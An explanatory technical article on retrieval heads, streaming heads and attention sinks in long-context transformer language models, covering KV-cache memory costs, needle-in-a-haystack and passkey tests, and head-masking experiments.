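# Retrieval heads versus local and streaming heads in long-context language models

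## Attention heads, stored keys and values, and tests of recall

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one place in a text to another. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers, each with a few dozen heads working in parallel. At each token, a head compares what the model has computed there with what it computed at earlier tokens, then adds a weighted blend of information from the earlier ones to the current token. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta used in much of the research, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

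When a model of that size answers a question from a 100,000-token document, each of its roughly thousand heads can by default attend to the whole document, which takes a great deal of memory. In 2024 several groups reported that many heads lose little when they can attend only to the first few tokens and a recent window, while others retrieve content from anywhere in the input. The groups used different tests, though, and produced different lists of the heads that need the full input.

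### What a head computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the formula at its centre. For every token, a head computes three vectors (short lists of numbers) by multiplying the token's current representation by matrices learned in training. They are the query, the key and the value. The head scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of the current token's query with the earlier token's key: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. It divides each score by the square root of the vectors' length, d, because long vectors otherwise give very large scores, which make training difficult. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one, and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

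$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

The sums run over the current token and all earlier ones. A causal mask excludes later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

For a head with d = 4, a query of (2, 0, 2, 0) and three tokens whose keys are (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), the dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is roughly (0.76, 0.33), which is mostly the first token's value with some of the other two.

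Concentrating attention on one token is harder in a longer context. A token with a score of 2 among 99,999 others with a score of 0 gets less than 0.01% of the weight. To get half the weight, it needs a lead of about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 99,999. A head that picks one token out of a long document must therefore score that token far above the rest. If its scores differ only slightly, it averages over thousands of values.

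Vaswani and colleagues described a layer as joining its heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by another matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results. Heads within a layer therefore work independently, so it is reasonable to talk about what a single head does, and to remove one and leave the rest running.

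### The memory that keys and values take up

A model processes the prompt during pre-filling, then produces the answer one token at a time during decoding. Because of the causal mask, later tokens can't alter an earlier token's key or value, so the model computes each once and stores it in the KV cache. It discards old queries because it doesn't need them again. *Llama 2* (2023) describes this caching as standard practice and adds that the memory it needs grows with the length of the context and the number of requests served together. The hardware must also reload the cached keys and values for every new token, which slows decoding.

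In the original design, multi-head attention, every head has its own query, key and value. In multi-query attention, all query heads in a layer share one stored set of keys and values, or KV head, but this could reduce quality. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed an intermediate design in *GQA*, grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares a KV head. They converted T5-XXL, an older Google model, by averaging the key and value matrices within each group and training for a further 5% of the original steps. With eight groups, the converted model averaged 47.1 on their summarization, translation and question-answering tasks, against 47.2 for the original, and took 0.28 seconds per sample instead of 1.51. Multi-query attention was slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, and scored 46.6.

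Llama-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, with 8 KV heads in each layer for its 32 query heads. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. One token therefore occupies

32 layers × 8 KV heads × 128 dimensions × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes.

At that rate, the keys and values for 2²⁰ tokens, a little over a million, take up about 137 GB. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, give the same figure and note that it exceeds the capacity of an 80 GB graphics processor. The same calculation works for larger models. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers and needs 327,680 bytes per token, which gives the 42 GB that Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Cache Me If You Can*, report for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

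Suppose half of the 256 KV heads keep every token and the other half keep only the first 64 and the most recent 256, the numbers Xiao and colleagues used in one test. A KV head with a full cache takes 537 MB at 2²⁰ tokens. One with a shortened cache takes 0.16 MB, however long the document grows.

| Llama-3-8B's cache | 100,000 tokens | 2²⁰ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| If every query head had its own KV head | 52.4 GB | 550 GB |
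| As built, with 256 KV heads | 13.1 GB | 137 GB |
| As built, with 128 KV heads cut to 320 tokens | 6.6 GB | 68.7 GB |

The size of the cache is therefore almost proportional to the number of heads that keep a full one. Total memory use falls by less. When Xiao and colleagues shortened the cache for half the KV heads in Llama-3-8B, memory use fell by a factor of at most 1.67. At least part of the gap must come from the model's weights, which take up about 16 GB (eight billion parameters at two bytes each) whatever the size of the cache.

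Because query heads share KV heads, an engineer can shorten a KV head's cache only if all the query heads that use it can do without the distant tokens. Each KV head serves four query heads in Llama-3-8B and seven in Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model that *RefineKV* (2026) uses for its tests alongside Llama-3.1-8B. To interpret a count of heads, one therefore needs to know whether it refers to query heads or KV heads.

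### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues studied two-layer, attention-only transformers and found induction heads, which repeat earlier text. After a sequence "A B … A", an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, the head helps predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

This takes two heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's representation, so B's representation records that A came before it. In the second layer, the induction head builds its keys from that information, so the query at the second A matches the key at B, and the head copies B forward. Researchers call a set of connected components like this a circuit. Elhage and colleagues checked their account on random tokens repeated three times, where the ordinary statistics of language don't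 help, and the induction heads still found the earlier copies.

When there is no earlier copy, the induction head puts its weight on the first token and contributes almost nothing. That token then acts as an attention sink, an early token that receives much attention although its content is irrelevant. The raw attention weight can be misleading because the head appears to be reading from the start of the text, but the value vector there is small, so little information moves. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the size of the value vector before plotting it.

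### Tests of recall

Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, is low when the model predicts each next token well on average. It is a poor guide to long-range recall because most tokens in ordinary text can be predicted from the few sentences before them. For example, *LongHeads* (2024) reports that LM-Infinite, which confines attention to a local window and the opening tokens, kept perplexity low at 32,000 tokens, but the model could find only about 10% of the numbers hidden in the text.

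Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023) described the passkey test in *Landmark Attention*. They repeated a few filler sentences about green grass and blue sky until the prompt reached the desired length, inserted a line at a random position giving a pass key between 1 and 50,000, and ended the prompt with a request for the key. They ran 50 such prompts at each length and counted an answer as correct if the first integer the model produced was the key. The original LLaMA 7B could retrieve the key from prompts up to slightly longer than its training length of 2,048 tokens, but failed completely on longer ones.

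gkamradt (2023), in *Needle In A Haystack*, published a more natural variant in November of the same year. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides a short statement in a long unrelated text and then puts a question that only the statement answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used a needle about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. They varied the length of the haystack from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and placed the needle at ten depths. They also checked by hand that the model could not answer from what it already knew, since a correct answer proves nothing about the context if the model would have given it anyway.

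Both tests are easy. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) observes that the passkey line stands out from its repetitive surroundings, and that almost any model can locate it within its working context length without understanding the text. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model can use a long document. Failure is more informative when a model finds the key with its full cache but loses it once some heads have a shortened one, because this shows that those heads needed the distant tokens. That is probably why researchers still use such tests. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) keeps nearly the same prompt, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) starts from the needle test.

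### Masking a head and shortening its view

Researchers study what a head does by masking it, also called ablating it, and seeing what the model can no longer do. The simplest form of masking multiplies the head's output by zero. Masking any heads may make a model worse, so the test needs a control. Wu and colleagues masked the heads that most often copied the needle, and compared the result with masking the same number of random heads. Without the copying heads, the model still wrote fluent English but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich. Masking random heads did much less harm.

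Masking one head at a time can miss a lot because another head may be doing the same work. When Wu and colleagues removed only the strongest copying heads, weaker ones still recovered part of the needle, so the model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park.

Xiao and colleagues instead left the heads on and restricted them to the first and the most recent tokens. Full masking tests whether the model needs a head, while restriction tests whether it needs that head's access to the middle of the text. For example, masking a previous-token head would seriously harm the model, since the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found depend on it entirely, but restricting it would do no harm because it hardly ever attends beyond the nearest tokens. Only restriction matters for saving memory, but an explanation of how the model works based on restriction alone would leave out half of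 the induction circuit.

### Distance, concentration and number

Much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating how far back a head attends, how concentrated its attention is, and how few heads perform a given function.

A model's design can limit how far back its attention heads reach. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, five out of every six layers can attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). In Llama-3-8B, every head can attend to the whole input, so researchers have to measure how far back each one attends in practice.

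Concentration is how unevenly a head distributes its attention weight across tokens, regardless of how far away they are. A previous-token head and an induction head that finds its match 50,000 tokens back are both concentrated, though only the second is long-range. A head can also spread its weight evenly over the last two hundred tokens, or over an entire book. Entropy measures concentration. It is zero when all the weight is on one token and highest when every token gets the same share. Neither a window nor a passkey test measures concentration directly, and a head that averages over a whole document might matter a good deal for identifying the document's general subject but contribute nothing to recalling a five-digit number.

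Wu and colleagues call their copying heads "sparse" because they make up less than 5% of all heads. The word here describes the model as a whole, not how any one head distributes its attention. Bhaskar and colleagues found other authors using "sparsity" to mean the share of attention weights that a method leaves unused, the share of heads confined to a local window, or the share of cached entries deleted after pre-filling.

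The sharing of KV heads among query heads could not alone explain the gap between Wu and colleagues' 5% and Xiao and colleagues' 50%. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 query heads and 256 KV heads. Five percent of the query heads is about 51, and these would use at most 51 KV heads, or 20%. Xiao and colleagues kept a full cache for half of the KV heads in a long-context version of that model. Wu and colleagues did not test Llama-3-8B, so their percentage may not carry over exactly.

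## Retrieval heads, found by what they copy

Wu and colleagues suspected that models recall facts from long inputs by copying them, much as induction heads repeat earlier text, except that the question determines what to copy. In April 2024 they tested this by recording which input token each head attended to most as the model wrote its answer. They published a revised version of their paper, with more detailed results, at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

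### The retrieval score

Wu and colleagues run a needle-in-a-haystack test in which the model always writes the most probable next token. At each step, they look up the input token to which each head gives its highest attention weight. If that input token lies in the needle and is the same as the token the model is writing, they count the head as having copied it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies:

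$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle, and g_h is the set of those that head h copies.

Suppose the needle is "eat one sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", each word is one token, and the model repeats the whole phrase. Four heads might behave as follows:

| Where the head's highest weight falls | Tokens copied | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| On the token the model is writing, except on "sunny" when the model writes "day" | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
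| On "Dolores" and "Park" when the model writes them, otherwise on the first token of the prompt | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| Always on the token just before the one the model is writing | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Always on the first token of the prompt | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The head in the third row attends to the needle almost throughout, but it scores no better than a head that never does.

When the model is about to write "Park", the last token it has processed is "Dolores", so a head that scores well attends from the new "Dolores" to the token that followed the old one. An induction head does the same. Either an ordinary induction head or a head that uses the question to find the needle could therefore score well. Wu and colleagues distinguish the two, and in the conference version they point out that earlier research on induction heads used smaller models and different tasks. Those differences are between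 the studies, so the heads themselves might still be the same.

Wu and colleagues used three needles, each with its own question and haystack. They tested each needle at 20 lengths and ten depths, for a total of 600 tests per model. They kept only tests in which the answer contained more than half of the expected words, according to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026), so the score describes what heads do when recall mostly succeeds. Wu and colleagues then averaged each head's scores and called it a retrieval head if the average exceeded 0.1. A head can reach that level by copying a little over a tenth of the needle in every test, or by copying all of it in a little over a tenth of the tests.

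The ranking of heads fluctuates over the first few tests and then settles. In Mistral 7B, a small open model, going from 10 needles to 100 hardly changed the results, so the method is stable, at least for needles of this kind.

### How many heads copy

Wu and colleagues scored the attention heads in models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen) with 6 to 34 billion parameters, plus Mixtral, which combines several expert networks. In every model, most heads copied little or nothing. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero, 25% to 52% scored between zero and 0.1, and 3% to 6% scored above 0.1. Between 0.1% and 0.8% scored above 0.5, according to the conference version.

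The scores fall off quickly even among the retrieval heads. Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head*, a copy of the documentation for Wu and colleagues' code, lists the scores of the top ten heads in Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 with further training on long inputs: 0.94, 0.92, 0.80, 0.62, 0.61, 0.56, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.40. Only six of the model's 1,024 heads (0.6%) score above 0.5. A figure caption in the conference version of the paper gives the share above 0.5 as about 3.2%, or about 33 heads, but that is probably the share above 0.1.

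The number of heads that count as retrieval heads depends heavily on the chosen threshold. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) applies a very similar test to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but requires a score of at least 0.5. For the same model, *From Interpretability to Performance* keeps the threshold of 0.1 and finds 40 heads.

Wu and colleagues also measured each head's activation frequency, the share of tests in which it copies at least one token. The head in the second row of the table above has a retrieval score of 0.2, but its activation frequency would be 1 if it copied those two words in every test. Twelve heads in Llama-2-7B-80K and 36 in Yi-6B-200K were active in every test. Wu and colleagues describe the 12 Llama heads as always attending to the required information, whatever the context, but this is true only in the sense that each copied at least one token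 every time. Since only six heads score above 0.5, at least six of the 12 copy half the needle or less on average. Other heads copy only in some contexts or on some tokens, and *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) tracks these changes from token to token.

After further training, mostly the same heads do the retrieval. Retrieval scores in Llama-2-7B, which has a 4,000-token context, had a correlation of 0.84 with those in its 80,000-token version. The correlation was 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Mixtral. A model trained only on short inputs therefore already has most of the heads that its long-context version uses to find a needle.

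The correlation between families was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different pretraining. But that figure is not very informative, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 19 in layer 16 is the strongest retrieval head in Llama-2-7B-80K, but there is no reason to expect the head in the same position in Mistral to have the same function, even if both models use the same mechanism. The high correlations within families are informative because the derived models start from the base model's weights.

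A later experiment with small models agrees, except that continued pretraining can evidently add retrieval heads as well as reuse the old ones. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) counts retrieval heads in models with 0.6 billion parameters before and after this training. Models with 128-dimensional heads went from 4 retrieval heads on average to 7, and kept all of the original ones. The count changed less in models with wider heads.

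### Masking the copying heads

To test whether models need the heads that copy the answer, Wu and colleagues masked heads, starting with the highest-scoring, and repeated the needle test with new needles. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 with its top 20 heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. With the top 50 masked, about 5% of the total, Llama-2-7B-80K, Yi-6B-200K and Mixtral all scored below 50. If only about 33 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K are above the threshold, then about a third of the 50 masked in that model hardly copy at all.

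Wu and colleagues found three kinds of error:

- Incomplete retrieval, where the model gives only part of the needle. This typically began once they had masked the heads that score above 0.4, which in Llama-2-7B-80K means only nine or ten heads.
- Hallucination, where the model makes up an answer. It became more common as they masked more heads. It also occurred in some tests without any masking, and there the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input.
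- Wrong extraction, where the model copies irrelevant text from the haystack. In the unmasked model this happened when the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage.

Errors made without masking are useful evidence because the model is intact. In the tests where the model answers wrongly, the retrieval heads' attention also goes wrong. This can't show whether either failure causes the other, since an earlier failure to understand the question could produce both.

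For a more realistic task, Wu and colleagues took paragraphs from recent news articles, which the model could not have seen in training, and had GPT-4 write questions and answers about them. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on these questions and on three standard benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MuSiQue (questions that require combining several facts). They ran the benchmarks with and without chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They scored the news questions and MuSiQue by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and scored GSM8K and MMLU by accuracy.

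| Score out of 100 | No masking | Top 50 retrieval heads masked | Top 100 | 50 random heads masked | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| MMLU, chain-of-thought | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MuSiQue, chain-of-thought | 11.4 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 11.3 |

The result is clearest on the news questions, where masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by 8.2 and 23.4 points compared with the unmasked model. The larger drop is 42% of the original score. Masking random heads made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues report the drops as 9.2% and 23.1%, but these are the gaps in points between masking retrieval heads and masking random heads.

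The evidence on chain-of-thought is weaker. Masking 100 retrieval heads almost eliminated correct answers on GSM8K, but masking 100 random heads also more than halved the score. On MMLU, the scores after masking 100 retrieval heads and 100 random heads differed by less than five points. On MuSiQue, the model did badly even without masking, and masking 50 random heads seemed to help. Some of the damage to reasoning is therefore not specific to retrieval heads, probably because a long answer gives a damaged model more chances to go wrong. But masking 50 retrieval heads lowered GSM8K accuracy about twice as much as masking 50 random heads.

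The mistakes also suggest that the model had lost access to the question. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to calculate his weekly distance. The correct answer is 540 metres. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong numbers, multiplying 6 sessions by 1 sprint by 60 metres to get 360.

When the model had to answer immediately, masking heads affected accuracy much less. On MMLU, accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 57.2% whichever heads Wu and colleagues masked, which fits their explanation that the model relied on knowledge stored in its weights. On GSM8K without chain-of-thought, accuracy never exceeded 2.8%, so masking could barely lower it.

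Random heads are also a weak control for general damage. Most heads in a model score zero, and many may matter little for any task, so a random set is likely to be less important overall than the top-scoring set. When *From Interpretability to Performance* masked more than 60 of the highest-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the benchmark score fell below 0.1, and the paper warns that masking too many heads makes the model produce incoherent repetitions. A failed needle test after heavy masking may therefore partly reflect general damage to the model. Testing the masked model on tasks that don't need the context, as Wu and colleagues did with MMLU, is a better safeguard than random heads alone.

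### What the score misses

The score checks whether the token a head attends to matches the token the model writes, so a head that finds the right passage but contributes its meaning in other words gets no credit. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that this limits the score's relevance to practical tasks.

In the conference version, Wu and colleagues reply that retrieval heads do more than copy. They asked a model to paraphrase a sentence about the clear waters of "Virelia's Crescent Lake". The model produced a reasonable paraphrase with 100 random heads masked, but wrote about a cascade at "Vire's Crest" with 100 retrieval heads masked. These few examples show only that heads which copy also help with paraphrasing, and a head that paraphrases without copying would still score zero.

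Gema and colleagues looked for such heads using NoLiMa, a needle test in which the answer depends on the needle's meaning and may share no words with it. For instance, the model may have to infer the answer "Yuki" from a phrase about the Eiffel Tower. They measured how much each head's output from the needle raises the correct answer's score, minus the same measure for an equally long span of text elsewhere. In their illustration, one head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds nothing that favours "Yuki", while another puts only 8% there and raises Yuki's score by 1.3.

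Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on NoLiMa with no heads disabled. Its score fell to 0.000 when Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads that their measure ranked highest, but only to 0.292 when they disabled the 50 with the highest copying scores. Disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. The copying heads therefore help somewhat with this task, but others matter much more. Computing the copying scores on NoLiMa itself did not find more important heads, as disabling the top 50 left the score at 0.337. Disabling the heads ranked highest by Gema and colleagues' measure did not impair arithmetic or recall of facts learned in training, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop to 0.000.

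Another limitation is that only the highest attention weight counts. A head that puts 50% of its attention on the first token and 40% on the correct needle token scores zero. But the value vector at an attention sink, such as the first token, is often very small, as Elhage and colleagues found for induction heads. If the sink's value vector is a tenth as long as the needle token's, the needle token contributes eight times as much to the head's output as the sink does. Conversely, a head that puts 1% of its attention on the correct token and spreads the other 99% evenly over 50,000 others gives each of those about 0.002%, so it counts as copying, and a head can get a high retrieval score this way even though nearly all its attention is elsewhere.

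The score also misses heads that help locate the needle, such as the previous-token head in an induction circuit. Others might identify what the question asks for or mark a sentence as relevant. These heads don't need to attend to the token the model is about to write, so they can score zero even if recall would fail without them.

Finally, the score can include heads that make the answer less likely. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studies copy-suppression heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the word the model is about to predict and lower that word's probability. Such a head can pass the copying test perfectly because the test records only where a head attends, not how its output affects the prediction. Gupta and colleagues adapted Wu and colleagues' score but excluded copy-suppression heads from the set they masked.

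### A replication, and whether the list is complete

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the central experiment on newer models. This preprint by an independent researcher is mainly about how models encode token positions, but Bayram first needed a list of retrieval heads. To find them, Bayram hid "The secret passphrase is", followed by five random letters and digits, in passages of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens from old books. Because the code was random, the models could not answer from memory.

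Bayram's detection method is simpler than the original. It runs the model once, looks at the position where the answer should begin, and counts how often a head's highest weight falls anywhere in the needle. The head doesn't have to attend to the very token that the model writes. With the same threshold of 0.1, this gave:

| Model | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42 | 4.1% |
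| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59 | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 8.5% |

These shares are close to the 3% to 6% that Wu and colleagues found, or somewhat higher, perhaps because the looser test also counts heads that find the needle without copying it. When Bayram compared this test with a stricter copying score in two models, the two methods picked out substantially different sets of heads. The results therefore agree on roughly how many heads are involved in retrieving the needle, but much less on which ones.

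Bayram counted the heads in 45 versions of OLMo-2, an open model, saved at different points during training. The count stayed near 100 for the first two trillion tokens, then rose quickly to between 300 and 449. The higher counts are hard to reconcile with the 87 heads in the finished model. Either many heads stopped attending to the needle late in training, or the count is sensitive to details of the set-up. All the counts also come from a single training run.

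The masking results are much clearer. Bayram masked the 87 heads in OLMo-2 and tested the model 50 times at each of three lengths, up to 4,096 tokens. The share of correct answers fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Masking 87 random heads from outside the list left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the 58 heads detected in that run reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.58, while masking 58 random heads did not reduce it. An answer counted only if all five characters were right, so a score of zero doesn't mean the masked model had no information about the code. Bayram loaded the models with their weights rounded to eight bits to save memory, though a check on OLMo-2 at higher precision found nearly the same heads. No one else has yet reproduced the results.

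In the OLMo-2 experiment, removing the 87 listed heads destroys recall, and the control shows that the loss does not come simply from having fewer heads. The listed heads are therefore necessary for this task as a group, but the same result could occur if only a few of them were responsible for recall.

If masking the listed heads destroys recall, that also doesn't show that the list contains every head that matters. If recall takes several steps, masking the heads for any one step will destroy it. In an induction circuit, for example, masking only the induction heads would stop the copying, even though the previous-token heads are just as necessary. To show that a list is complete, a researcher would have to mask the heads outside it and find that the model can still recall the needle.

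The random control can't rule out essential heads outside Bayram's list. OLMo-2 has 937 such heads. If ten of them were essential, a random choice of 87 would miss all ten about 38% of the time. Even if it included one or two, other heads might do the same work and hide the loss.

The Qwen2.5 result is direct evidence that a list can be incomplete. With every detected head masked, the model still gave the exact passphrase in 58% of tests. It could not have guessed five random characters, so heads outside the list must have carried them from the needle to the answer. Those heads may already have been doing this before the masking, or may have contributed more once the listed heads were masked.

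Gupta and colleagues measured this second possibility on a short task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In models of different sizes trained on the same data, they masked enough retrieval heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name (a logit is a token's score before the softmax). In Pythia-410M, the rest of the network made up for the entire loss. In Pythia-12B, 0.38 logits of the loss remained. Masking can therefore seriously understate what a head normally contributes, especially in small models. The task uses a single sentence, so compensation may differ in long documents.

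Different lists of retrieval heads can also pass the same masking test. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) selected the top 5% of heads (58) in Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both text and images, once with inputs of about 8,000 tokens and once with inputs of about 128,000. The two sets only partly overlapped. Masking the heads found on short inputs reduced retrieval from inputs of 100,000 tokens or more to 9.1% for text and 0.0% for images. Masking the heads found on long inputs reduced both to 0.0% on inputs of 8,000 to 35,000 tokens. A collapse in recall after masking therefore does not prove that a list is the only correct one. The heads common to both sets may be responsible, or each set may contain a different essential part of the mechanism.

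Wu and colleagues suggested that engineers might save memory by dropping most of the KV cache for the roughly 95% of heads that are not retrieval heads. This could harm recall if the list of retrieval heads is incomplete. The heads that kept Qwen2.5 at 58% after masking were all outside Bayram's list, so cutting their access to distant tokens could remove the recall that remained.

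## Streaming heads and attention sinks

Before Wu and colleagues identified retrieval heads, researchers tried a cruder way to save memory: cutting every head's cache to the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that this can ruin a model's output as soon as the first tokens drop out of the cache, even when those tokens are irrelevant to what follows. Guangxuan Xiao, the first author, later led the work on DuoAttention.

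"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" reports the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a cache of 1,024 tokens. When the cache held only the most recent tokens, perplexity was 5,158.07, about as bad as picking each token at random from a list of 5,000. When it held the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needs some tokens at the start of the text, but their content hardly matters.

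The size of the collapse depends on the model. The next table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books, with a total cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others:

| Initial tokens kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
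| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Pythia and Falcon got worse without the initial tokens but did not collapse. Xiao, Tian and colleagues recommend keeping four initial tokens, though only Llama-2-7B needed more than one.

Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps four initial tokens and a window of recent ones in every head. It also numbers tokens by their place in the cache, so the apparent distance to the initial tokens never exceeds the cache length. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that without this renumbering, when a similar window left the initial token at its true distance, perplexity rose by a factor of about 1.8 in Mistral-7B and 3.2 in Llama-3.1-8B by one million tokens.

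With StreamingLLM, perplexity stayed stable over four million tokens, but the model can't use anything that has left the window. Xiao, Tian and colleagues say that the method does not extend the context. It works well when old text is irrelevant. When they joined the questions of ARC-Easy, a school science test, into one long stream, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 71.34% correctly with StreamingLLM and 3.58% with a plain window. It answered 71.25% correctly when it saw each question on its own.

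### Why unused attention goes to the first token

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. If it spreads the weight over all the earlier tokens, it adds an average of their values to the current token. To add almost nothing, it can put nearly all its weight on a token with a tiny value vector, as induction heads do when the current token has not appeared before. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) calls this a "no operation" and notes that a head with all its weight on one token outputs exactly zero only if that token's value is zero.

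In the earlier example, a head's three tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0, and its output was about (0.76, 0.33). If the text also starts with a sink that has a score of 6 and a value of zero, the sink's exponential is 403, compared with 11 for the other three tokens together. The sink therefore takes 97% of the weight, and the output shrinks to about (0.02, 0.01). If the sink then drops out of the cache, softmax shares its weight among the other three tokens, and the output returns to about (0.76, 0.33), 37 times as large.

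Xiao, Tian and colleagues averaged attention over 256 short sentences in Llama-2-7B and found that heads above the first two layers attended heavily to the first token. They argue that the collapse occurs because removing this token changes the attention weights in most of the model at once, and heads that were contributing almost nothing start adding noise. Oskin tested a similar change in Mistral-7B by redistributing a head's attention on sinks evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. In the two layers tested, this did more harm than switching the head off.

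The first token makes a convenient sink because the causal mask lets every later token attend to it. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied how sinks form by training a one-layer, one-head transformer on an artificial task. Each token usually depends only on the one before it, but after any of three trigger tokens, the model has to repeat the token that preceded the trigger. The head learned to attend to the preceding token at triggers and to the first token everywhere else. During training, softmax shifted attention towards the token with the smallest value vector, and the extra attention pushed that vector closer to zero.

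OLMo-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, showed the same pattern. In one of its later layers, the share of attention on the first token and on full stops rose quickly to at least 90% during training, while those tokens' value vectors shrank. Guo and colleagues measured this on a single prompt of two short sentences, so the exact share may differ for other text.

If sinks exist because the weights must sum to one, removing that requirement should remove them. In the artificial task, no sink formed when Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which allows every weight to be zero.

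The evidence from language models is less clear, but it suggests that the sum-to-one requirement is probably not the whole explanation. Xiao, Tian and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters and a modified softmax whose weights can sum to less than one. It needed four initial tokens in the cache to reach a perplexity of 18.01, and with only one its perplexity was 19.90. A model trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text reached 18.01 with that as the only initial token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4, which has a built-in sink parameter, can still put substantial attention on the first token.

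### What a streaming head can do

In the streaming pattern, a head attends only to a few sink tokens and a window of recent tokens. A head is a streaming head if restricting it to this pattern has little effect on the model's output. StreamingLLM imposes the pattern on every head, while DuoAttention does so only on selected heads.

A head can use a window of recent tokens to help combine the pieces of a word that spans several tokens, link an adjective to its noun, or pass on the previous token, as in the induction circuit.

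This local processing probably also helps long-range heads retrieve information later. Oskin used Mistral-7B's weights to trace which earlier heads contribute most to the keys used by 248 other heads. For 167 of them, the strongest contributor was in the first two layers. Those contributors put 49% of their attention on the preceding token, compared with 1.8% for heads in general. A head that finds a name 50,000 tokens back may therefore depend on what a streaming head added to that name's key when the surrounding words were still recent.

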